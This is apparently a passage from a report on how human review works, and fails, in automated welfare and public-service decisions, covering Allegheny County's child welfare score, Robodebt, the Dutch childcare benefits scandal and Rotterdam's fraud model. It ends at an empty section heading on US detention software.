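Poland's government abandoned profiling in 2019 because of a Constitutional Tribunal ruling the year before. The Tribunal found that the government had broken data protection rules by listing the personal data for profiling in a ministerial regulation instead of a statute. The Human Rights Commissioner had brought the case after a campaign by the Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights group. Putting the list in a statute would have met the Tribunal's objection without making counsellors' reviews more careful.

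### Allegheny County: mistakes that workers could catch

The child welfare tool in Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, produced the most encouraging results. Hotline workers take reports of possible abuse or neglect and decide which families to investigate. Since 2016 the tool has given them a score from 1 to 20, based on the family's records in county databases. For the highest scores, the default is a mandatory investigation unless a supervisor approves an exception.

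For a time, a software fault made the tool miscalculate some of its inputs, so workers saw scores that were too high or too low. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova later worked out what the scores should have been, which let them compare how workers responded to correct and incorrect scores. In a 2020 paper, they report that the tool changed workers' decisions, but that workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

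The workers had heard the caller's allegations, which the tool did not take into account, and they could look up the family's history themselves. A worker who read that a family had no earlier reports had reason to distrust a score of 19. The study is less informative about errors in the model's design, because those would affect the corrected scores too. Maria's caseworker could do as well as these workers only if she had the payslips and read them.

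Hao-Fei Cheng, Logan Stapleton and colleagues examined four years of decisions in the same county for a 2022 paper. If the county had followed the algorithm alone, the gap between the shares of black and white children whose cases were investigated would have been 20 percentage points, but with the workers' decisions it was 9. In interviews, workers said they weighed the whole situation and adjusted for what they saw as the tool's limits. The results on accuracy were less clear, so the smaller gap does not prove that workers chose the right families. In Virginia's most responsive courts, by contrast, discretion widened the racial gap.

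### Reading an override rate

Even careful reviewers may override few recommendations. Suppose a system gives the wrong answer in 3 per cent of cases, and reviewers catch half of these errors and never overrule a right answer. They will override only 1.5 per cent of recommendations, and a critic who saw only that number could easily accuse them of rubber-stamping. An agency may still be tempted to measure review by the override rate, because overrides are easy to count.

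More generally, let *e* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, *c* the share of those that reviewers catch, and *f* the share of right recommendations that reviewers mistakenly override. Then:

- override rate = *e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *f*
- errors left after review = *e* × (1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*) × *f*

The override rate depends on three unknowns, so very different offices can have the same rate. The invented offices below each handle 10,000 cases.

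| Office | Wrong recommendations | Overrides | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good system, careful reviewers | 300 | 150 (1.5%) | 150 |
| Good system, overrides at random | 300 | 150 (1.5%) | about 440 |
| Poor system, reviewers catch few errors | 2,000 | 150 (1.5%) | 1,850 |
| Good system, reviewers override too often | 300 | 1,000 (10%) | 700 |

In the last office, reviewers catch all 300 errors but also overturn 700 correct decisions, so the office would make fewer errors without the reviewers. A target for overrides would be a bad idea, because officials could meet it by overturning decisions at random.

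Polish counsellors changed 0.58 per cent of profiles. If they had caught half of the wrong ones and never changed a right one, the tool would have been wrong about 1.2 per cent of the time. That is hard to believe of a formula its designers had adjusted to produce fixed shares. Counsellors may have corrected some errors through the answers they ticked, and people can disagree about the right profile for someone, but it is more likely that most wrong profiles went through unchanged.

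To tell whether reviewers are checking recommendations carefully or just approving them, an agency has to compare how often they override wrong recommendations with how often they override right ones. The two rates will be about the same for a reviewer who approves everything or overrides at random. De-Arteaga and her colleagues could make this kind of comparison because of the software fault, and an agency can make one deliberately by planting errors in some recommendations.

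Complaints and appeals add some information, but they miss people who don't know that a decision was wrong, and Poland allowed no appeals. Records of how long officials spend on a file, and which documents they open, can show that a review was impossible. A caseworker who approves Maria's refusal in ten seconds without opening the payslips cannot have checked them, but one who keeps them open for ten minutes may still not have read them. Where officials enter the data themselves, the agency also needs a log of changes made before the system calculates its result.

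These figures should cover individual reviewers as well as the office, because an average would hide the reviewers whose overrides improve on the algorithm. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found that 90 per cent of the bail judges studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10 per cent beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. They seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked and to overreact less to dramatic recent events.

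Errors will be harder to measure with language models. Kentucky's checklist and Allegheny's score each followed a fixed formula, so researchers could recalculate what the output should have been. There is no such formula for a refusal drafted by a language model, so someone has to decide the claim again to find out whether the refusal was wrong.

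## What did Robodebt take away from human review?

Robodebt removed officials' duty to find out what a person had actually earned before demanding money back. From July 2015 to November 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services, which paid welfare benefits under the name Centrelink, used tax records to claim back supposed overpayments from hundreds of thousands of people. In Robodebt's main phase, most cases were meant to run without any official, whereas Polish job counsellors could change the computer's result, though they seldom did. The software was rule-based automation, not AI. It compared two totals, divided one by a number of fortnights and applied the benefit rules.

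Much of the evidence comes from a royal commission, a public inquiry that can compel evidence. Its head, Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints her overview of the scheme.

### One data match, two procedures

In an invented case, Tom, a builder's labourer, earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the financial year. He then loses the job and lives on benefits for the other half, correctly telling Centrelink that he is earning nothing. His employer reports A$26,000 to the tax office and gives the whole year as the period of employment, which the tax rules allow. A data match between the two records shows a gap of A$26,000, although Tom owes nothing.

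Glenn (2017), in *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system*, describes how officers used to handle discrepancies. Richard Glenn was the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government. Data matching produced about 300,000 likely discrepancies a year, and officers investigated the 20,000 highest-risk cases. If Tom's file was among them, an officer read it, contacted him and asked for payslips. If he had none, she could legally require his employer to hand over payroll records for each fortnight. She could also clear up trivial mismatches, such as when a person had declared wages from "Maccas" and the tax record gave the company's proper name. Guidelines let her spread annual income evenly over the year only after she had tried "every possible means" of getting the real figures.

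From September 2016, software sent a letter to Tom's online account or last known address, giving him 21 days to "confirm" his income online. Holmes found that staff had deliberately left the compliance team's telephone number off the letter to force people to respond online. If Tom had moved and never saw the letter, the software sent a reminder, averaged his income, calculated a debt and issued a notice. If he logged in, he would see a correct annual total, but confirming it could produce the same false debt. To avoid this, he had to enter his pay for each fortnight, perhaps from five years earlier, although Centrelink's website had told people to keep payslips for six months.

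| Step | Until mid-2015 | Manual phase, from July 2015 | Online phase, from September 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files | About 20,000 a year | 100,000 | 783,000 expected in 2016–17 |
| First contact | An officer | A letter asking the person to phone | A letter sending the person online |
| Who obtains missing pay records | The officer, from the employer | The person | The person |
| If the records stay missing | Averaging as a last resort | An officer averages | Software averages |

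This was a decision default, and usually only the recipient could stop it. The New Daily (2023) reports that Kathryn Campbell, who headed the department, told the commission she had thought it achieved procedural fairness "by ensuring the recipient had received the correspondence". In the 2015 pilots, only about 40 per cent of people got in touch after the first letter. By late January 2017, 76 per cent of the people in the online system had debts based on averaging, which officers had previously used as a last resort.

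### How averaging invents income

Benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight, while the tax figure covers up to a year. Dividing Tom's A$26,000 by 26 assigns A$1,000 to every fortnight, including the 13 in which he earned nothing.

The size of the false debt depends on the benefit rules. Suppose, for simplicity, that the full benefit is A$550 a fortnight and that each dollar earned above A$100 reduces it by 60 cents. Averaged earnings of A$1,000 then reduce the benefit by 0.6 × 900 = A$540, to A$10.

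| Per fortnight | Fortnights 1–13, in work | Fortnights 14–26, on benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged earnings | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit paid | None claimed | A$550 |
| Benefit due on actual earnings | None | A$550 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | None claimed | A$10 |
| Apparent overpayment | None | A$540 |

Over 13 fortnights the apparent overpayment is A$7,020. The scheme added a 10 per cent penalty, which brings Tom's debt to A$7,722.

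If the employer had reported the exact dates of the job, the software would have divided by 13, placed A$2,000 in each working fortnight and found no debt. But exact dates would not have helped someone whose pay varied from one fortnight to the next. Averaging can also favour the recipient. Under the same invented rules, a woman who earns nothing one fortnight and A$200 the next has an average of A$100, which does not count, so a real overpayment could disappear. Glenn confirms that some people benefited, but according to AUSPUBLAW's *Government Debt Collection After Robodebt*, averaging gave a wrong result in 95 per cent of pilot cases and usually overstated the debt. Students were especially at risk because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide, according to an article in The Conversation by an expert who wrote a report for the commission.

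Glenn's report includes the real case of Ms C, who was studying and doing casual work for several employers in 2013. She agreed with the annual totals on the screen and received a debt of A$4,386.09. She asked for a reassessment in November 2016 and later sent payslips, but in December a debt collector demanded the full amount. In January 2017, after a manual reassessment, the department cut the debt by 88 per cent, to A$507.55. By then she had written to tell the minister that she had lost a job because of the stress.

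### The savings depended on removing the officers

In its May 2015 budget, the government expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years from a package of welfare measures, with most of the savings coming from Robodebt. The proposal to Cabinet was for 866,857 reviews and gross savings of A$1.1 billion, or roughly A$1,270 per review. At the old pace of 20,000 files a year, officers would have needed 43 years to finish them. The plan worked financially only if officials stopped making the inquiries, and Holmes describes the reduction of human involvement as critical to the predicted savings.

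The government had a reasonable case for acting, because the old procedure left about 280,000 discrepancies a year unexamined and some were real overpayments. But officers had already picked out the files with the largest gaps and highest risk, which Holmes thinks had probably yielded most of the recoverable money. The scheme never came close to the promised savings. Human Services overestimated both the number of debts and their average size, and then had to bring in many short-term staff to deal with enquiries.

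### How many people, and how much money?

Published counts of victims range from 381,000 to more than 500,000, mostly because they measure different things. The Australian Computer Society reports that 526,000 people received debt notices, which fits the "more than 500,000 victims" in the government's statement (Albanese, in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*). Mortgage Business gives more than 400,000, probably counting only people whose debts were based at least partly on averaging. The lowest figure, 381,000, covers people the government later refunded.

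These refunds came to A$746 million by the commission's count, and the government wrote off debts totalling A$1.751 billion. Press reports value the class action settlement of November 2020 at either A$1.2 billion (The New Daily (2023)) or A$1.8 billion (iTnews), but both sums are mostly refunds and cancelled debts, not compensation for harm. In September 2025, after an appeal, the government offered another A$475 million. A year later parliament passed a law on these payments (OPAX, *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026)). About 125,000 people will receive them, and the payments will not count as taxable income or reduce benefits (AAP News, *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*). Compensation came too late for some families, because several people took their own lives while the government was pursuing them for false debts (The New Daily (2022)).

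### Warnings that stopped nothing

In late 2014, before the scheme existed, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare law, gave the first warning that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. In February 2015, Human Services passed on advice to ministers that the plan would need a change in the law. By 3 March, the proposal for Cabinet stated that no legislation was needed and did not mention averaging.

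Deception is part of the explanation. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) examined six people whom Holmes had referred to the commission. It found that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, according to *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026), a statement by the independent member of parliament Kate Chaney. A general manager at Human Services had intentionally misled Social Services officials while they were preparing the Cabinet submission, and a deputy secretary at Social Services had intentionally misled the Ombudsman's investigation in 2017.

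By about September 2016, the compliance manager knew that averaging was affecting more people than intended. That month the department expanded from a trial with about 1,000 people to sending 20,000 letters a week. In December the Australian Council of Social Service explained the averaging error to the minister in writing, and newspapers were soon reporting many wrong debts. In February 2017 an official named Taylor emailed Campbell about a "very dramatic change" in how compliance staff assessed income, and in July a senior tax official asked for assurances about the use of his agency's data, according to The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*.

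Glenn, the Ombudsman, might have stopped the scheme in April 2017, but he concluded that its debts were accurate on the information available to the department. That is true of Tom's debt only if one ignores how little information the department had tried to get. Social Services had sent Glenn a new in-house opinion that supported averaging as a last resort. When he pressed for the 2014 advice, officials gave it to him with a false explanation of why it no longer applied. Ministers then cited his report as proof that the scheme was lawful.

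Meanwhile, members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions, were setting aside debts because averaged income alone could not prove them. Human Services complied with each ruling but kept averaging income in other cases. Its arrangements with Social Services required it to refer the rulings there for a possible appeal, but it did not. Rulings at this level were unpublished, so other recipients could not easily learn of them. In August 2018 an outside law firm advised in a draft that the law did not permit averaging, but the departments never had the draft finalised.

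In 2019 a recipient named Masterton took her case to the Federal Court. The department recalculated her debt as zero, hoping to end the case without a ruling. In September the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, found that averaged tax data could not support a debt without further evidence. The government settled a second case, Amato, and announced on 19 November that it would no longer raise debts on averaged income alone.

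The tribunal's members met most of the conditions for meaningful human review. They had the evidence, the legal skill and the authority to reach a different result, but each decision applied to only one debt. The officials who could have changed the rule for everyone had promised ministers savings.

### Automation or an unlawful policy?

On one reading of Robodebt, automation removed the check that would have caught the error. An officer with the employer's payroll records would have seen that Tom's wages stopped halfway through the year. On another reading, averaging was unlawful whether or not it was automated, and officials doing it by hand would have caused the same harm. The Australian Public Service Commission's *Part A* lists four phases of the scheme, which allow a rough test of the two readings because staff involvement changed while averaging continued.

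In the manual phase, officers handled every file, but they no longer asked employers for records, and when a recipient did not answer, they averaged the tax figure by hand. The error still got through with a human reviewer present, which supports the second reading.

Managers also brought staff back after the outcry. From February 2017, an officer took over if a recipient disputed any part of the assessment or had neither payslips nor bank statements. Letters went by registered mail, carried a telephone number and gave people 28 days from receipt. These changes probably prevented some wrong debts, especially for people who had never received the first letters. But averaging continued for almost three more years. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) counts 220,439 online reviews before 2017 and 928,751 in the two later phases, so about four in five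 took place after staff had returned.

The returning staff were often poorly placed to help. According to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, the department hired short-term workers without the necessary expertise and would not review debts without payslips or bank statements. Glenn had recommended that the department use its legal powers to obtain records for people who could not get them. An officer who reopened Tom's file without those records would have had the same A$26,000 figure and no better way to divide it.

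The policy therefore explains the error better than the software does. Managers ended the inquiries to employers in July 2015, more than a year before the full online system started. But automation explains much of the error's scale. Officers worked through 100,000 files in the manual phase, and the online system could send that many letters in five weeks. Everyone who responded in the manual phase spoke to an officer who could listen to an explanation, and the online system was designed to avoid those conversations.

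This test is incomplete because nobody seems to have measured the accuracy of each phase. Human Services told Glenn that it had not modelled how often averaging overstated debts. He found that about 20 per cent of the people it contacted turned out to owe nothing, much the same as under the old procedure. This is some evidence that the data match itself had not got worse, but it does not show that the other debts were the right size. The 20 per cent would also exclude anyone who owed nothing but never saw the letter.

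Current AI could do some of the work that was too expensive in 2015. A language model could read a year of payroll records and detect that Tom's wages stopped in December, but only if the agency obtained the records. Using a model could also make a wrong debt harder to contest, because Tom could check an average with a calculator but not a model's reasoning.

### What has changed since

The *Report* of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the government consider a single legal framework for automation in public services. Under its recommendations, people affected by automated decisions would have a clear path to review, departments would explain in plain language how the process works, and independent experts would be able to examine the rules and algorithms. The report also suggested a body to monitor and audit automated decisions.

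The government accepted these recommendations in November 2023. A year later, its *Robodebt Royal Commission Implementation update* (2024) marked both as "ongoing", and btw.media reports that the official update of March 2026 did the same. The government moved to regulate automated decisions in July 2026, with the Attorney-General in charge, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. Three years after the commission there was still no general law, though The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* overstates the case when it reports that there is still no government commitment to safeguards.

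Chaney introduced her own bill on 7 September. It would require risk assessments and explanations and generally prohibit automating discretionary judgements, according to a summary in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026). The bill was still before parliament that month.

The government has done more to repair outside review. A new tribunal opened in October 2024, and its members must report systemic problems in government decisions. The Attorney-General's Department says the tribunal also publishes significant rulings. This should make it harder for a department to keep losing the same argument in private. But in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, Carney (2026) imagines another flawed automated scheme and first asks how citizens would discover that automation might be the problem.

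Automation has continued since Robodebt. Services Australia, the agency that replaced Human Services, had over 600 automated processes in October 2024, according to its *Automation and Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025-27*. About 95 per cent of its automation is rule-based, as Robodebt was. The agency promises a human check of AI outputs "where appropriate". In one of its set-ups, an officer completes particular tasks within a claim, and the software then takes the claim to an automated outcome. The officer does part of the work, but may finish before there is a result to review.

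In October 2026 the government was also about to resume some severe automated penalties for welfare recipients. It had begun suspending them more than two years earlier because of an error-ridden IT system and failures to implement social security policy, according to *'Flawed and dangerous' welfare compliance reboot* (Brookes, 2026). Officials promised IT changes, better guidance and training.

### Computer-generated disability budgets

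The National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) pays for disabled Australians' support, and the government plans to use an algorithm to determine their funding. Weisenberger (2026) reports in *I-CANnot. Is the computer algo replacing the clinician up to the task?* that, as of September 2026, nobody had validated this algorithm and the medical devices regulator had not approved it. Parliament had passed a broader NDIS reform on 19 August, amid what Weisenberger describes in *Robodebt encore?* (2026) as denials about automation.

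How much discretion staff will keep is disputed. In *Safeguards are urgently needed to prevent a Robodebt repeat* (2026), Kate Chaney MP warns that new tools in aged care and the NDIS leave "little capacity for humans to override" the computer's decisions. An opinion piece in The New Daily (2026) about automated tools in government services goes further, claiming that a reviewer, even at the tribunal, can only order another assessment, after which the system decides again.

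If that holds for NDIS budgets, review would be weaker than it was under Robodebt, when tribunal members could at least cancel the debt in a case they heard. Suppose a woman needs someone with her at night because of seizures, but the assessment has no question about this. A reviewer may see exactly what is missing and order a second assessment, but it would have the same questions and produce much the same budget.

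These are critics' accounts, and the arrangements could still change because the agency plans to phase in many of the reforms. Under the new law, according to NDIS (2026), participants can ask for an early reassessment if their needs or living arrangements change significantly, and the agency has 90 days to decide whether to do one. That doesn't help someone whose needs haven't changed but whose budget was wrong from the start. Assessors might still influence the budget through the answers they record, as Polish counsellors did with their profiles.

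## What could reviewers see in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal?

Dutch officials who checked childcare benefit claims could see each claim but not why a risk model had selected it, and they never saw the claims the model had let through. Robodebt's online system raised most debts without an official's involvement, whereas the Dutch tax administration, which paid the benefit, kept people involved at several points. Even so, it wrongly treated an estimated 26,000 recipients as deliberate fraudsters between 2012 and 2018, according to Bouwmeester's *System failure in the digital welfare state* (2023).

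The benefit covers up to 96 per cent of childcare costs for parents on low incomes and about a third for those on high incomes. The tax administration pays it in advance and works out the final amount later, so many parents have to pay something back. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the government pursued fraud ever more harshly from 2011. Families lost their homes, went bankrupt or broke up over debts of tens of thousands of euros. The cabinet resigned over the scandal on 15 January 2021.

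By June 2021, 42,000 parents and caregivers had come forward as victims, and 19,000 of them had received at least €30,000. The state was still processing compensation claims in 2025.

### How the model picked a claim

From April 2013 to November 2019, the tax administration ran new and changed claims for childcare and rent benefit through a "risk classification model". Developers built it by comparing past claims that officials had classed as correct with those they had classed as incorrect. The model assigned points to several dozen risk factors and added up the points for those that applied to a new claim. A claim therefore scored higher the more it resembled earlier claims classed as incorrect. The model was partly self-learning, so it could change as new cases came in without a programmer rewriting it.

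One factor in the model was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no", and a "no" raised the score. The government told Amnesty International that this did not make nationality a risk factor. The model did not distinguish between a Ghanaian and a German, but it scored both higher than a Dutch citizen with the same claim.

The software approved low-scoring claims automatically and sent those with the highest scores to an official. Payment stopped until the official had dealt with the file. Suppose that Amina, a hospital cleaner without a Dutch passport, and her Dutch colleague Anouk submit identical claims. Suppose also that each scores 64 on the other factors, that not having Dutch citizenship adds 8 points, and that claims over 70 go to an official. Anouk is paid at once, but Amina scores 72 and has to wait.

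The official who opened Amina's file would learn that the model rated it high risk, but not why. She could check the childcare contract and payslips thoroughly and reach the right answer without discovering that Amina's citizenship had led to the review. An explanation of the score would have shown that citizenship was a factor, though it might have made some officials more suspicious. In an experiment, the Dutch civil servants who resisted an algorithm's score had a written evaluation that contradicted it, but Amina's reviewer would have to find such evidence herself.

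Officials changed many of the claims they checked. A minister's letter to the lower house, Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2023), reports that the model sent more than 90,000 claims for manual handling between 2014 and 2019. Officials lowered the benefit in over two thirds of them and raised it in almost 6,000, so they had the authority to decide in a claimant's favour.

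The high share of reductions might mean that the model was good at finding errors, or that officials who applied strict rules found fault with most files they opened. To tell the difference, the tax administration would need to know how often officials reduced claims chosen at random. In 2023 it was still examining a sample of files to explain the results. Some reductions were probably justified, for example where people had claimed rent benefit for a home that did not qualify.

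### A missed payment of €200

Once an official found a mistake, rules unrelated to the model determined what happened next. Suppose Amina's childcare costs €12,500 a year. The benefit covers €12,000 and she should pay the other €500, but she pays only €300. Under a proportional rule, she would return €192, or 96 per cent of the €200 she did not pay. The tax administration instead treated a late or incomplete contribution, or a missing signature on the contract, as grounds to reclaim the whole benefit, so Amina would owe €12,000. A high earner with the same childcare bill who made the same mistake would owe about €4,160, because he had received less.

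An official might also label Amina a fraudster. The tax administration automatically assumed intent or gross negligence for anyone with that label who had received more than €10,000 in a year or had to repay more than €3,000. Amina would then lose the right to repay in instalments. Amnesty International found that nobody verified this assumption. The €3,000 threshold was a very crude decision default, which the tax administration used to process thousands of requests for payment plans more quickly.

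Officials also had little incentive to clear people. The tax administration had to show that its fraud detection recovered enough money to cover its costs, and clearing Amina would recover nothing. When parents asked which document was missing or wrong, they often got no answer.

Parents could go to court, where judges had the independence and legal authority that a benefits official lacked. But for years the Council of State, the highest court for these cases, upheld the all-or-nothing reading of the law. It abandoned that reading in October 2019 and later acknowledged that it had kept to it for too long. Even a careful judge could do little for Amina while applying the same rule as the official. Bouwmeester attributes the scandal's length partly to this weak control by the courts and partly to parliament.

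### The blacklist and the box marked "1x1"

Separately from the risk model, the tax administration kept a register of fraud suspicions called FSV, which became known as a blacklist. It held about 270,000 entries from three departments, according to Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Staatssecretarissen van Financiën* (2021). The consultancy PwC examined 450 of the 9,084 people whom the benefits department had entered between 2014 and 2019 to estimate the register's effects on the whole group. PwC's *Onderzoek effecten FSV Toeslagen* (2021) found that staff at a fraud desk had chosen the people in this group by hand, and reported no known link between the register and the risk model in either direction.

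About one in five entries was an information request rather than a suspicion. In one example, a parent had phoned to ask how much longer a check would take because the family was running out of money. Around 4,500 employees could read the register in its early years, and the department deleted the entries of only 21 of the 9,084 people.

Each entry had a box marked "1x1". The benefits department ticked it to signal possible fraud, but the debt collection department took a tick to mean proven fraud. Because of the tick, a collector could refuse a parent's request for an affordable payment plan or for help with a debt settlement.

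Enbergs, Nouws and Dobbe, in *Unsafe Social Welfare Systems*, state that the box was ticked "by default" before any manual assessment, in cases where people had unknowingly submitted a faulty tax return. They cite PwC's report, but its figures do not support a default that covered everyone. The box was ticked for 4,108 of the 9,084 people (45 per cent), with a share of 57 per cent in childcare cases and 21 per cent in rent cases. These people were also in the register because of benefits, not tax returns. An earlier draft, PwC's *Effecten Fraude Signaleringsvoorziening op toeslaggerechtigden* (2021), reports that the box was ticked for some people at the moment of registration. Staff therefore sometimes ticked the box before anyone had investigated, but the official evidence does not show that the software ticked it automatically or that a standing rule required it.

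For the collector, the effect was much like a workflow default, although no AI was involved. She started from a mark that someone else had made, and the register kept no log of who had made it. To check it, she would have had to piece together the parent's file, and PwC's researchers needed about ten computer systems to do that. She was supposed to ask the benefits department whether the parent was to blame for the debt, but PwC found that collectors under work pressure sometimes looked up the mark instead.

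According to the PwC draft, a 2014 work instruction made an entry in the register a reason to refuse debt settlement, so some collectors may not have misunderstood the register.

Collectors refused a payment plan or debt settlement to about 1,000 people with a tick. PwC thinks the tick caused some of these refusals but could not fully establish the link, because collectors may have had other reasons for refusing.

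The same files contain some evidence that a second reviewer helped. A few specialist coordinators checked fraud cases, and many of the surviving case reports show that the first judgement was revised in the parent's favour. But reports were missing for about 4,000 of the 5,800 people who officials found had received money they were not entitled to. Staff may have handled the cases with reports more carefully anyway, so the cases without reports could have contained more errors or fewer. Of roughly 2,300 people who sent in evidence, about 500 never got a reply.

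### How much of the harm came from the model?

The model discriminated, but it was probably not the main cause of the families' ruin. The harsh approach to fraud began before the model came into use in April 2013. The model also selected roughly 65,000 rent claims and only 25,000 childcare claims, yet the scandal arose over childcare, where the sums were large and a parent could have to repay the whole allowance because of a small mistake. Rent claimants may have suffered harm that received less attention, but the contrast suggests that the rules for recovering money mattered more than how claims were selected.

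Officials also discriminated without using the model. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, they searched a database and investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality. The alert had concerned at most 2.5 per cent of them.

But the model's influence reached further than the manual checks. Staff added its scores to the files of people they suspected of organised fraud, and the Tweede Kamer letter of 2023 names several group investigations that began partly because of high scores. In one of them, officials investigated 41 people and stopped at least one benefit for 15. A small percentage of the people the model selected for manual checks were also on the blacklist or were labelled with intent or gross negligence, but the tax administration does not know whether the checks led to this. Nobody can therefore say how many of the 26,000 families came under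 suspicion because of the model.

In February 2024, a parliamentary inquiry into Dutch fraud policy published its report. *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law") concluded that government, parliament and the courts had together let harsh laws and an obsession with fraud crush people's lives. Amina's case fits that conclusion. Even without the model, a tip or a database search could have brought an official to her file, and she would still have owed €12,000. If the model had been used with a proportional rule, she would have faced an unfair delay and a bill for €192.

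The discrimination was wrong in itself, regardless of how much it added to the debts. The Dutch data protection authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million in December 2021 for its use of nationality data, and €3.7 million in April 2022 for the blacklist.

### Why case selection escapes review

Many safeguards for automated decisions depend on whether a person made the final decision. The official in Amina's case did, but she had no way to override the choice of Amina instead of Anouk.

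The tax administration also kept a watch list, separate from the risk model. Every new claim or change by someone on the list went to manual review. PwC found that 4,343 of the 9,084 people in its study had been on this list, for an average of 4.8 years. For 773 of them, at least one check took more than six months. Officials concluded that about 1,200 people in the study had received their benefits correctly, but around 400 of them stayed on the list afterwards, so their new claims still went to manual review.

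The results of checks can then feed back into the model. Enbergs and colleagues report that until 2019 the tax administration used data from the watch list to train and test its risk models. In the invented example below, two groups make the same number of mistakes, but officials check one group four times as often.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Claims with an error | 50 | 50 |
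| Claims that officials check | 100 | 400 |
| Errors they find | 5 | 20 |
| Errors found per 100 claims | 0.5 | 2 |
| Errors found per 100 checked claims | 5 | 5 |

If developers treat every unchecked claim as correct, group B looks four times as risky. The next model then sends even more of group B's claims to officials, who find even more errors. If developers train the model only on checked claims, this distortion disappears. But the training data may still be skewed if officials judge group B more strictly, or if they chose whom to check based on tips and prejudice. In either case, careful review does not solve the problem, because each error reviewers find in group B is real.

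Agencies can also use scores for purposes nobody tested them for. For joint inspections with other agencies, the benefits department put forward 107 addresses at least partly because of the model's scores, including 56 for which the score was the only reason. According to the Tweede Kamer letter, residents' benefits later changed at 11 of the 107. The letter does not establish how many addresses inspectors examined, so these figures do not give an error rate, but they offer little reason to trust the score for choosing addresses to inspect.

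### Rotterdam's suspicion scores

Rotterdam used a similar but more complex model on its 30,000 welfare recipients from 2017 to 2021. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative journalism organisation, obtained the model, its code and, through a mistake by the city, the training data. The model used 315 pieces of information about each person, including age, gender, language skills and caseworkers' subjective comments, some of them about physical appearance. It combined 500 decision trees into a score between 0 and 1. Each tree was a short series of questions that corrected errors left by earlier trees. The city investigated the people with the highest scores, about 1,000 a year on average. Some only had to send in bank statements, but inspectors visited others at home and counted their toothbrushes.

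The developers had trained the model on people the city had already investigated, each labelled "fraud" or "no fraud". The "fraud" label included unintentional violations, so the model may partly have learned to predict who fills in forms badly. This would particularly disadvantage people with poor Dutch, whose language skills also raised their scores.

According to the city's own evaluation, the model was 50 per cent more accurate than choosing people at random. If random checks found violations in 20 of every 100 households, checks on households the model selected would find them in 30, and the city would investigate the other 70 for nothing. Random checks would find fewer violations and burden 80 innocent households, but they would spread that burden over everyone, while the model concentrated it on groups such as young people, parents and women.

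The journalists isolated the effect of gender by comparing scores from two copies of the data, one in which everyone was a man and one in which everyone was a woman. They did the same for other characteristics. They could then see what raised a score, but not whether the groups with higher scores broke the rules more often, because the city withheld those results on privacy grounds. Rotterdam's code already contained a test for over-represented groups, which the city confirmed it had not used. The city suspended the model in 2021 after internal assessments found bias that the city could not remove.

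Even a fair-minded inspector at someone's door could not have discovered any of this. The same test should work on a language model that ranks claims, since testers can change one fact in a file and run the model again. This may be more useful than asking the model to explain its ranking, because a fluent explanation may not match what produced the ranking.

### The British test

IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported on 19 November that Britain's Department for Work and Pensions is testing an AI model that picks claims for review in Universal Credit, the country's main benefit for working-age people on low incomes. The department says that staff will make all the decisions, and the Dutch tax administration could have said much the same about the claims its model selected. Critics of the British test still worry about bias, secrecy and stress for claimants.

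Four weeks earlier, the department had answered a question from the Conservative MP Ben Spencer, who had asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation each year, how many of these referrals proved justified, and how the results differed between groups protected by equality law. The department said in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) that it does not use AI or machine learning "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation", and it gave no figures.

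That answer is compatible with the test. The reviews are meant to check claims at risk of being incorrect, which is not formally a fraud investigation. The word "directly" also does not rule out an official referring a case after a review. But the distinction may matter little to a claimant if a review can lead to an investigation.

The Dutch case also differs in important ways. The department plans to add up to 3,000 staff to its counter-fraud teams, so officials may have more time for each case. It has also promised gross savings of £14.6 billion from its work on fraud, error and debt by the end of 2030–31. That target puts less direct pressure on reviews than requiring fraud detection to pay for itself, but managers could still come to prefer reviews that reduce payments.

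To answer Spencer's question for the new model, the department would have to record whom the model selects and what reviewers find, broken down by group. It would also need to review a random sample of claims that the model did not select. Otherwise it would know only how often staff found errors in the claims the model selected.

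## How have automated systems changed review in immigration and border-data decisions?

People still formally make immigration and border-data decisions in American and British agencies, but the conditions they work under have changed. The US immigration enforcement agency altered its software so that it could no longer recommend releasing anyone. British enforcement staff have to explain why they reject a computer's recommendation, but not why they accept one. British asylum caseworkers can start from an AI summary of an interview that may run to 50 pages. Britain's tax authority stopped child benefit for nearly 24,000 claimants because travel records suggested they had emigrated, and left them to prove that they had not. Only the asylum tools use a language model, while the other systems apply rules, add up points or match data.

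### A detention tool that stopped recommending release

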